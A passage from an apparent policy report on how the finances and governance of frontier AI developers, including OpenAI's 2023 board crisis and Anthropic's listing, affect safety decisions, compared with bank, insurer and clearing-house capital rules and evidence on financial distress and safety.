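With the exit clause, Halyard would have to pay for only 90 days of training computing. It would gain cash during the pause, which it could extend for as long as its customers stayed. With take-or-pay, pausing saves nothing, and its managers may feel they should train on chips they are paying for anyway. But they could also use those chips for safety tests at no extra cost.

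The period over which a supplier counts the minimum matters too. If Amazon counts it over the whole ten years, Anthropic could use little in one year and catch up later, but an annual minimum would not allow that.

A 90-day exit clause has a serious drawback for the developer if the supplier can use it too. If SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace the computing capacity, perhaps at high short-term prices. SpaceX could also threaten to leave to get better terms. Amazon has no such right under the cloud contract. A clause that let only the developer suspend the contract would be better for safety, though the supplier would charge for it.

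Buying from several suppliers also helps a developer. Before the share sale, PitchBook (2026) argued that Anthropic's share price would reflect extra risk unless the company showed a credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029.

### Suppliers that also own shares

Many of the companies that sell computing to AI developers also invest in them. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Amazon's investment in OpenAI, worth $50 billion if made in full, came with a $100 billion expansion of OpenAI's cloud contract over eight years. At $12.5 billion a year, the full investment would pay for four years of the expansion.

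The same companies paid for much of Anthropic's latest fundraising. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as the buyers in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing. All six make or design chips, or rent out computing power. Broadcom has now bought shares in Anthropic, agreed to buy its notes, supplied its chips and guaranteed some of its lease financing.

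These companies would have mixed incentives during a pause. A cloud company with a take-or-pay contract gets its minimum payment whether or not the developer pauses, but if it also owns shares in the developer, it would lose money if the developer's value fell. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Augment cites a Fortune report that the rising value of these stakes produced about half of both companies' recent AI profit gains. But Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might win customers if Anthropic withdrew a model.

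A supplier without voting rights can still bargain hard over the next contract. Microsoft once had a right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so it could claim the business before anyone else. OpenAI also could not develop products jointly with other companies. When Microsoft loosened these limits in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI could then make its deal with Amazon, which gave it another source of money and chips and made it less dependent on Microsoft.

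### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company in November 2023 but lost a dispute with its funders and staff within five days. Investors had no board seats. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

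When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, Microsoft could not vote to reverse the decision, but it supplied OpenAI's computing and had a license to use its technology. Semafor reported that weekend that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment was coming as cloud computing rather than cash. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job running a new research group and was ready to hire any colleagues who followed him.

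OpenAI's employees also stood to lose money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back as chief executive by 22 November, with a mostly new board, and the share sale later went ahead. Microsoft received a non-voting seat on the board.

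It is hard to say how much the share sale influenced the employees, because many of them admired Altman and the board barely explained its decision. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Staff might react differently to a pause whose reasons they understood. But a board's legal control gives it much less power when a funder with its own chips and a license to the company's technology can offer the entire staff new jobs.

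### Who can overrule whom?

OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty legally protects directors who hold back a model, but it does not force them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public who fears an accident cannot. At a listed company, shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

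In 2019, OpenAI adopted a cap on investors' profits. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap did little to reduce commercial pressure, because someone who had invested $10 million could still earn up to $1 billion. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and can appoint or dismiss all of its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release. Under conditions agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety questions. Investors can't vote these conditions away, but they can ask OpenAI to seek changes. If OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, one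 person Fortune (2026) interviewed would not be surprised to see the company seek them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust does not run the company and cannot dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it elects could outvote the others. In early October, however, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and the rules then in force let the chief executive break a three-to-three tie.

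| | Who chooses the directors? | Who can overrule that choice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The nonprofit's existing directors | Nobody by vote |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | Not investors; the attorneys general can enforce their conditions |
| Anthropic before listing | The trust (4), ordinary shareholders (2), preferred shareholders (1) | A large enough majority of investors could end the trust |
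| Anthropic since listing | The trust (4), a vote the founders control (3) | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large majority of shareholders could override the trust, and the required majority rose over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). AI Lab Watch criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details, since shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust. In June 2026, Fortune still described investors' power to end the trust as a "kill switch".

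After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Amazon, Google and other outside investors lose that power. Employees could still put financial pressure on the trust, as OpenAI's staff did on their board. Their special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which should reduce their personal motive to do so.

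The power of Anthropic's founders comes from a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so Amodei does not control it alone. If they can't agree, it generally follows the votes of the public shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The share has no fixed expiry date, but the company must begin a process to retire it if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days. The share was a late addition, as Legal 500 found no founder share in the first draft prospectus.

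Public shareholders who object to a pause the founders want will lose any vote on it. But if the trust's directors refuse to release a model, the founders cannot remove them without help from employees. Both groups have financial interests. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged.

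### Do votes help a company that needs money every year?

Whoever controls a company's votes can decide how it uses the money it has, but can't make anyone provide more. After its share sale, Anthropic could survive several years of flat revenue, so its founders could overrule impatient investors for some time. A developer with only a few months of cash would have to persuade those investors before going ahead.

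The founders' share makes it easier to raise money without losing control, because it keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares the company sells. But each sale still reduces the existing owners' stake in the company. Suppose Halyard has a founders' share like Anthropic's, needs $300 million a year, and is worth $1 billion before each annual sale of shares. New investors would get 23% of the company each time, leaving the original owners with 59% after two years. If a pause cut Halyard's value to $500 million, new investors would get 37.5% each time, and the original owners would have only 39% after two years. The founders would still win every vote, but employees who are paid in shares would own much less and might leave.

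Investors do not seem to mind weak voting rights when they expect growth. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, shares in such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Anthropic also sold its shares above the planned price range, even though the buyers did not get control.

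That evidence comes mostly from founders who used their control to pursue growth, so it doesn't show what investors would pay if founders used that control to give up revenue for safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of decisions that may conflict with shareholders' financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Investors bought the shares after that warning, but they may have thought the warning was unlikely to matter.

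### What a stock-market listing changes

A listed company can raise money from far more investors, so a refusal by a few private funders matters less. Its employees also no longer need a private investor to organize a sale of their shares. At OpenAI in 2023, Thrive could have stopped such a sale by withdrawing. At Anthropic, most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading.

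Employees can now see within minutes how a safety decision affects their wealth. Some of the dates when Anthropic's staff and investors can sell more shares follow its earnings reports. If the company announced a pause just before one of those dates, employees hoping to sell could lose much of what they expected to receive.

Quarterly results would also show the cost of a pause within months, but no one would see an accident that the pause prevented. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus commits to less. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow the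 overall pace of development only if the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay individual models that fail safety tests.

Public shareholders will sometimes favor caution over speed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised such issues at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could not force a change because Mark Zuckerberg controlled the votes. Anthropic's founder share would be just as effective against investors who thought the company was taking too many risks.

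A listing also creates legal duties about what the company tells investors. Anthropic must regularly report its main risks and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about something important. If it claimed a model had passed a safety test that managers knew it had failed, shareholders who lost money could sue. US rules also give listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

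These disclosure duties protect investors, so they only partly cover dangers to the public. A failed test on an unreleased model might matter a great deal to the public but not enough to investors to require disclosure. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to use vaguer language. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but thezvi argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

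## How are banks, insurers and clearing houses kept solvent, and how do AI developers differ?

A listed AI developer must disclose its finances to investors, but no rule makes it keep a minimum amount of capital or cash. Banks, insurers and clearing houses all face such minimums, and their supervisors can restrict or close a firm that falls short. The rule for clearing houses, which must hold enough to cover at least six months of expenses, best fits a developer's accounts. The rules for banks and insurers rely heavily on records of past losses, which developers don't have. None of the three rules covers harm that the firm never has to pay for.

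### Capital and risk-weighted assets

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standard for bank capital, Basel III. The committee has no direct power over banks, so national regulators have to turn its standards into law.

The main test divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets. The Bank for International Settlements defines a risk-weighted asset as the amount at stake multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. Calder Bank is an invented lender whose assets carry typical weights.

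| Calder's assets | $ million | Risk weight | Risk-weighted, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Business loans | 850 | 100% | 850 |
| **Total** | **1,550** | | **1,000** |

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* requires a bank's common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profit, to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Two wider measures of capital, which also count certain bonds whose holders take losses before depositors do, must reach 6% and 8%. Calder passes all three tests because it has $90 million of common equity, or 9% of its risk-weighted assets, and $35 million of such bonds.

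Banks must also keep a "conservation buffer" of common equity worth another 2.5%, bringing the total to 7%. National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% when lending grows dangerously fast. They announce an increase up to 12 months ahead, but a cut takes effect at once so banks can absorb losses in a downturn. The most systemically important global banks face a further surcharge of 1% to 3.5%, which rises with the damage their failure could do.

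Regulators also use a cruder measure, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. US rules set a minimum of 4% (eCFR), and large banks must also meet a 3% version that counts more of their exposures. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the leverage ratio increasingly requires more capital than the risk-weighted rules do, which some critics say breaks the link between capital and risk. It also finds that the rules US regulators have adopted or proposed since 2025 would lower required bank capital on net. The changes to the surcharge for the largest banks were still proposals in July 2026.

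### A loss that uses up the buffer

Suppose Calder writes off $30 million of business loans. Its common equity falls to $60 million and its risk-weighted assets to $970 million, so its ratio drops from 9% to 6.2%. That is above the 4.5% minimum but inside the buffer, where the bank must keep part of its earnings.

| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |
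| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| Above 7% | 0% |

If Calder earns $10 million the next year, it must keep $6 million. It can spend the other $4 million on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. To pay out more, it must raise the difference from investors. It can keep lending as usual, because the restrictions apply only to payouts.

The Basel Committee kept the restrictions mild near the top of the range so that banks would not treat 7% as a new minimum. Even so, as Saporta noted, banks are reluctant to use the buffer. The Committee also says that a bank that has used up its buffer may not justify generous dividends by predicting a recovery, or pay dividends to look strong. Supervisors can set a deadline for rebuilding the buffer.

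A further loss of $20 million would lower Calder's ratio to 4.2%, below the minimum. A US bank below the minimum must give regulators a plan to restore its capital, and they limit its growth in the meantime. If its equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have to take it over within 90 days.

Limits on payouts would have little effect on a developer like Halyard, which has no profits to distribute. It runs down its capital by paying for computing and staff, and the Basel buffer does not restrict that kind of spending.

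### Thirty days of cash, stress tests and living wills

A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash, so Basel III has a separate liquidity test:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days of stress

The ratio must be at least 100%. Calder has $1,425 million of deposits, made up of $1,000 million of insured household savings and $425 million of uninsured company deposits. The standard assumes that customers withdraw about 5% of the household savings and 40% of the company deposits within the month, which comes to $220 million. If borrowers repay $40 million in that time, the net outflow is $180 million. Calder holds $200 million of cash and government bonds, so its ratio is 111%.

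In a stress test, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invents a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose over the next nine quarters. Each bank's buffer equals the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If Calder were large enough to be tested and its projected ratio fell from 9% to 5.5%, it would need a buffer of at least 3.5%.

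A resolution plan, or living will, is for when a bank's capital runs out anyway. In it, the bank identifies the services that must continue, such as payments, and the staff, contracts and computer systems they depend on. It explains how the authorities could sell, restructure or close each part of the bank. Regulators can reject a plan they don't find credible and make the bank simplify its structure, so writing the plan can make a bank easier to close even if nobody follows it in a crisis.

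### What critics found after 2008 and 2023

Before the 2008 crisis, banks could lower their capital requirements without lowering their risk. US rules gave ordinary mortgages a risk weight of 50% but top-rated mortgage-backed securities only 20%. A bank with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million of capital. If it sold them and bought $100 million of the securities, it needed only $1.6 million, although repayment still depended on the same kind of homeowners.

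Banks could also get permission to calculate risk weights with their own models. The British lender Northern Rock received permission in June 2007, which reduced the capital it had to hold, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its dividend. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) recounts how bank regulators later set a floor under these calculations. A bank's risk-weighted assets can no longer be less than 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's risk-weighted assets are 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard weights. The bank must use 101.5, so it needs a third more capital than its models imply.

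In 2023 the main problem was the speed of withdrawals. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the next day. The liquidity ratio assumes that withdrawals, even of uninsured company deposits, are spread over a month. US rules had exempted the bank from the ratio, but a bank that met it exactly would have run out of cash within two days of such withdrawals.

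Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio had also looked healthy, at about 12%. It owned long-term bonds that had lost about $15 billion as interest rates rose, nearly as much as its equity, but the rules let it leave that loss out of the ratio. Credit Suisse passed its capital and liquidity tests too, and still needed a rescue ten days later. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

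These failures show that a firm can meet a capital ratio while its real risks grow, especially if it helps choose the numbers used to calculate the ratio. Capital is still useful, since a bank with more of it can absorb a larger loss.

### The charge for operational risk

Banks also need capital for accidents, fraud and lawsuits, which are closer to the dangers of AI than unpaid loans are. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The definition includes legal risk and defective products, but excludes reputational damage.

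The charge starts from the bank's "business indicator", a measure of income averaged over three years. The bank needs capital worth 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. An earlier version of the rule, also published by the BIS, used gross income because a bank that does more business is likely to have larger operational losses. A multiplier then adjusts the result for the bank's own history:

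capital = C × ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ C)^0.8)

Here C is the charge based on income, L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over ten years, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a C of €1.47 billion.

| Losses over ten years | L, € billion | Multiplier | Capital required, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
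| €98 million a year | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| One loss of €10 billion | 15 | 2.10 | 3.08 |

After a €10 billion disaster, the bank needs only €3.1 billion of capital for operational risk. The formula suits losses that happen often enough for the past decade's average to be a fair guide to the next. For a danger that has never happened, it can lower the capital requirement even as the risk grows. A developer with no accidents in ten years would get a 46% discount, however dangerous its models had become.

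A young firm wouldn't get the discount yet, because banks with less than five years of good loss data normally face a charge based on income alone. Some countries ignore past losses altogether. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of banks that share data on operational losses, shows that Canada counts past losses and Australia does not.

Income is also a poor guide to a developer's risk. If a supervisor used Anthropic's average revenue for 2023 to 2025 as the business indicator and treated dollars as euros, the charge would be about $220 million. At the revenue rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would be about $11.3 billion. The three-year average is meant to smooth out good and bad years, but it lags far behind current revenue when a company is growing this fast. An unreleased model earns the developer nothing, so it adds nothing to the charge even if it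 is dangerous.

### Insurers and the 1-in-200-year loss

Insurers in the European Union must have enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 possible years. An insurer can estimate how much it needs by simulating 10,000 versions of the coming year, with different storms, lawsuits and market crashes, and ranking them by how much it loses. It needs enough capital to cover the losses in every version except the worst 50. The United Kingdom uses the same standard, but US states use a different method.

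Most insurers use a standard formula instead of their own simulations. It calculates a 1-in-200 loss for each kind of risk, then combines them on the assumption that they won't all go wrong together. If an insurer could lose $300 million on its investments and $400 million on its property policies, with a correlation of 0.25 between them, it needs:

√(300² + 400² + 2 × 0.25 × 300 × 400) = $557 million

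Simply adding the two risks would give $700 million. An insurer that falls below its requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to carry it out. A second, lower threshold works more like a bank's minimum, and an insurer that stays below it for three months loses its license.

An insurer that exactly meets a 1-in-200 standard every year has about a 5% chance of losing more than its capital at least once in ten years. The standard doesn't account for the size of the worst losses, so an insurer that would lose $600 million in its worst 50 simulated years needs the same capital as one that would lose $600 billion.

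Catastrophic AI risk comes mostly from unlikely but very large losses. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-250 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm that a court would make it pay for, and faces no other risks. A rule requiring enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss would require none, because the harm is less likely than that. If the chance were 1 in 150, the rule would require $500 billion. Nobody has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart, so the requirement would depend almost entirely on whose guess the regulator accepted.

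Insurers cover some rare events, such as large earthquakes, despite having little direct experience of losses. They have geological records and engineering models of how buildings fail, and they can limit how many houses they insure in one city. AI developers have no record of how often a capable model causes a disaster, and copies of one model can fail in many places at once.

### Clearing houses and six months of expenses

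A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and completes the deal if either defaults. Its members post collateral to cover those defaults. Regulators also require it to keep its own money for ordinary business trouble, such as falling revenue, a cyberattack or a lost lawsuit. The aim is to keep trading going while the clearing house recovers or hands over its work.

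The standard comes from two international committees of regulators, known together as CPMI-IOSCO, and also applies to payment systems and similar institutions. Its text appears in CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2025). Each institution must hold "liquid net assets funded by equity" worth at least six months of current operating expenses, on top of what it holds against members' defaults. It must also have a board-approved plan for raising more equity.

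Under proposed guidance in CPMI-IOSCO's *FMIs' management of general business risks and general business losses* (2025), an institution's liquid assets and its equity must each reach the required amount. The institution may leave depreciation out of the expenses used to calculate that amount. Halyard pays out $1,100 million a year, so it would need $550 million of each, equal to six months of spending.

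| Halyard, $ million | Liquid assets | Equity | Meets the six-month minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 600 | 800 | Yes |
| 31 December, no new money | 300 | 400 | No |
| 31 December, after borrowing 300 | 600 | 400 | No, too little equity |
| 31 December, after selling 300 of shares | 600 | 700 | Yes |

Under the double test, Halyard cannot meet the requirement with borrowed cash, and a company whose equity is all in servers does not pass. Neither the Basel capital ratio nor the 30-day liquidity ratio rules out both cases.

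Anthropic would pass easily today, because six months of expenses at its third-quarter rate is about $35 billion, roughly a quarter of the cash and short-term investments it held in September. It probably also passes the equity test because it has sold so many new shares. But the minimum is based on current expenses, and Anthropic's contracts will raise its computing bill for years. The guidance suggests that an institution consider counting large, lasting cost increases it can foresee.

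Six months of expenses is the minimum, and the institution must hold more if recovering or closing down in an orderly way would cost more. Under the guidance, its estimate of that cost should allow for lost revenue, extra pay to keep essential staff, fees for ending contracts, and insurers who pay late or refuse a claim. This second calculation could matter far more for a developer. Halyard has promised to pay $600 million a year for computing, so if it closed and still owed its supplier for one more year, that bill alone would exceed the $550 million minimum.

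CPMI-IOSCO surveyed 34 institutions from 27 jurisdictions and found that some held the six-month minimum without calculating what recovery or closure would cost. Some had no plan for closing after a business loss, and a few had no recovery plan. Most of those with a plan for raising equity relied mainly on contributions that investors could refuse to make. The institutions took part voluntarily and described their own practices, so their actual practices may be worse.

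The guidance was still a proposal when comments closed in February 2026. The WFE, which represents exchanges and clearing houses, objected that the existing standard already works and that the changes could amount to new capital requirements. The WFE's members would have to pay for any increase, but it is right that the regulators offer little evidence from actual failures. CPMI-IOSCO itself reports a lack of historical data on business losses that threatened a clearing house, but warns against confusing "unknown risk" with "no risk".

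Clearing houses are a better precedent for AI developers than banks are. Regulators based clearing houses' minimum buffer on how long an orderly recovery or closure might take, so they did not need to know the probability of a rare loss.

### Can a developer suffer a run?

A developer's funding looks very different from a bank's.

| Per $100 of assets | Calder Bank, before its losses | Halyard, 31 December |
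|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 6 | 40 |
| Customer deposits | 92 | 0 |
| Other debts | 2 | 60 |
| Cash and easily sold assets | 13 | 30 |
| Computing promised but not yet delivered | 0 | 300 |

Halyard has a lot of capital by a bank's standards. It could lose 40% of its assets before its equity ran out, compared with 6% for Calder. But Calder expects a profit in a normal year, while Halyard expects to lose all its equity. Halyard's recorded debts also exclude its five-year, $3 billion computing contract. Basel rules count some commitments that a bank has not yet recorded as assets, such as undrawn credit lines, but they include nothing designed for a contract like Halyard's.

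A developer has no deposits, so it is much less exposed to a sudden run. Its shareholders can't ask for their money back, and a lender usually has to wait until a loan falls due or the developer breaks a covenant. A 30-day liquidity ratio would therefore cover too short a period. Halyard could meet it comfortably every month until shortly before it ran out of cash.

Customers and staff can leave faster than investors. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which customers can cut immediately, and within days of Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. No bank rule measures this kind of run, and liquid assets would help only if the company could use them to persuade people to stay.

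Funding matters most for a buffer meant to keep a developer in business or pay for a pause. Both purposes require enough money to cover months of bills, so the clearing houses' approach is more useful than the banks'.

### Whose losses count?

Bank capital works partly because a bad loan reduces the equity of the bank that made it, which gives shareholders a reason to avoid the next one. A bank's failure can also damage the wider economy, so the largest banks must hold extra capital, but supervisors can see most of the original losses in the bank's own accounts.

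An AI accident may not affect the developer's accounts. If a model helps someone damage a hospital's computer system, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. The developer loses equity only if it compensates them, pays a fine or loses business. The Basel charge for operational risk would reflect the compensation and the fine, but not any harm that victims could not trace or prove in court.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons why firms take too little care, including liabilities larger than their assets, financial distress and the hope of a government bailout. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest, but the first reason follows from arithmetic. A developer with $400 million of equity loses the same $400 million whether its accident costs the public $1 billion or $100 billion. More capital would give its owners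 more to lose, but a buffer based on six months of expenses does not depend on how much harm the developer could cause.

The most important difference for compensating victims is how much of a loss capital requirements can cover. A bank supervisor can make shareholders bear nearly all of a plausible loss by raising the required capital ratio a few percentage points, but no capital ratio would be enough to cover the largest AI accidents.

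### Backstops and supervisors

Bank capital rules are one part of a larger system. In the United States, deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households have no reason to join a run. Central banks lend to solvent banks that are short of cash. If a bank is insolvent, a supervisor can take control on a Friday and often reopen it under new owners on Monday. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government protected even its uninsured depositors, which may have made other large depositors less careful about where they put their money.

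AI developers have none of these arrangements. Mehta argues that this makes prevention more important, because a central bank can supply cash in a banking crisis but nobody has an equivalent tool to stop a harmful AI system from spreading. Mehta is right about the harm, but a developer's shortage of cash is easier to fix, since a government could lend it money as it lends to banks. However, developers that expected such a loan might keep smaller buffers.

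Mehta also points out that a supervisor cannot check a model's capabilities on a balance sheet, and that AI capabilities can change within weeks or months. Banks get up to a year's notice before Basel's countercyclical buffer increases. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter of 2026, so a requirement announced a year ahead could be badly out of date before it took effect. Mehta uses "buffer" to mean safety tests and controls on models, and does not propose that developers be required to hold money.

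Anthropic's shares now trade every day, and investors trade some of the debt behind its computing deals, so Mehta's claim that no market continually reprices a developer's risk needs qualifying. A supervisor can watch those prices for signs that Anthropic may struggle to pay its bills. The prices reflect much less of the danger to the public, because investors in a company with limited liability can lose no more than they put in.

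A supervisor would also need staff who could check a developer's figures and the legal power to act on what they found. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had both, but the Federal Reserve's own review of the bank's failure concluded that they had seen serious weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

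## Do firms short of money cut back on safety?

A supervisor who required developers to hold more cash would be assuming that firms short of money are less safe. Most studies of airlines, workplaces and polluting factories support that assumption, but some found no effect or the opposite, and firms also cut back on safety when business is good. Nobody has measured the effect at an AI developer, and some of the best-documented pressure on safety work is at Anthropic, which has plenty of cash.

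### Why owners might take a bad bet

Suppose Halyard owes $600 million, due in a year, and its next model is ready except for four months of safety tests. If it finishes the tests, its assets will be worth $620 million when the debt falls due. If it skips them and releases the model early, it is equally likely to add $200 million to its assets from new customers or to lose $300 million from a serious failure. On average, releasing early loses $50 million.

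Releasing early is still a good bet for the shareholders. Finishing the tests leaves them with $20 million. Releasing early leaves them with $220 million if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly, an average of $110 million. Because they have limited liability, they don't have to cover the company's debts if it goes badly. The creditors bear most of the risk. They would receive $600 million after full testing but an average of $460 million after an early release.

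Jensen and Meckling (1976) described this incentive, which economists call risk-shifting, in *Theory of the Firm*. The incentive weakens as owners have more to lose. If Halyard's assets were worth $1,000 million, its shareholders would have $400 million of equity and bear the whole $300 million loss. Releasing early would then reduce their average outcome to $350 million.

Heavy debt can also discourage safety spending that would pay for itself. Suppose Halyard has a one-in-five chance of a $300 million accident, which a $30 million security upgrade would prevent. The upgrade would prevent an average loss of $60 million. But if Halyard has only $20 million of equity, $56 million of that benefit goes to creditors, who would otherwise go partly unpaid after an accident. Shareholders would have to put in $30 million to gain $4 million. With $400 million of equity, they would receive the full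 $60 million and have good reason to pay for the upgrade. Myers (1977) explained this problem, known as debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*.

A valuable future business makes owners more careful, because they lose it if the company fails. But an AI developer's future business may depend on releasing models before its competitors do. The table adds future profits worth $200 million to the early-release example, then shows the result if a successful early release raised them to $500 million.

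| Shareholders' average outcome, $ million | Finish the tests | Release early |
|---|---|---|
| Equity of 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Equity of 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Equity of 20, future business worth 200 | 220 | 210 |
| Equity of 20, future business worth 200, or 500 if early release succeeds | 220 | 360 |
| Equity of 400, future business worth 200, or 500 if early release succeeds | 600 | 700 |

More capital makes Halyard's owners protect what the company already has, but it doesn't stop them from racing for a much larger prize. The table also leaves out any harm to the public that Halyard would never have to pay for.

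### Plentiful cash can pay for reckless projects

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (Jensen, 1986) argues nearly the opposite, that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on expansion that benefits them more than the owners. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) studied eleven companies that received large sums from lawsuits. Managers mostly kept the money and used it to keep the company independent, often through new investments. Eleven companies is a small sample, but the windfalls did not improve the companies' business prospects, so the study separates the effect of having cash from the effect of having good prospects.

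The argument applies strongly to frontier AI because a developer with more cash can train a more capable model. Halyard cannot pay for a $1 billion training run with $300 million in the bank. It can with $3 billion, and the resulting model might be more dangerous than anything it could have built before. An airline short of money flies much the same planes with less maintenance, whereas a developer short of money may do less testing but may also train a smaller model.

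Jensen thought debt would help because it forces managers to pay out cash they might otherwise waste. But at a developer with large computing bills, debt could give managers a reason to release a model sooner, because they need cash for next month's payment.

### Airlines, workplaces and recalls

Airlines are a good source of evidence because maintenance is expensive and investigators record accidents carefully. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially if they were smaller carriers. Rose compared accidents with earlier profits, which made it less likely that the link only reflected accidents reducing profits.

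*Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986) found no clear link between airlines' profits and their accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that a real effect can be hard to detect in a modest sample. *Financial Health and Airline Safety* (Noronha and Singal, 2004) used credit ratings instead of profits and found that airlines with stronger ratings had fewer mishaps. The airline evidence therefore leans toward a link between financial health and safety, but finding one took decades of accident records.

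Phillips and Sertsios (2013) studied late flights and mishandled bags on US airlines in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but improved once they entered bankruptcy. US bankruptcy law protects an airline from its creditors while it keeps flying, so the strain can be greatest before it files. Late flights and mishandled bags are not safety problems, though, and passengers notice them much sooner than they would notice poor maintenance.

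Workplace injuries are common enough to allow stronger tests. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from US workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher in companies with more debt. They also rose after companies unexpectedly lost cash and fell after an unexpected gain. Bad management could explain the link with debt, since the same managers might both run up debts and neglect safety. But a sudden change in cash doesn't change who is in charge, so it is better evidence that money itself affects injury rates.

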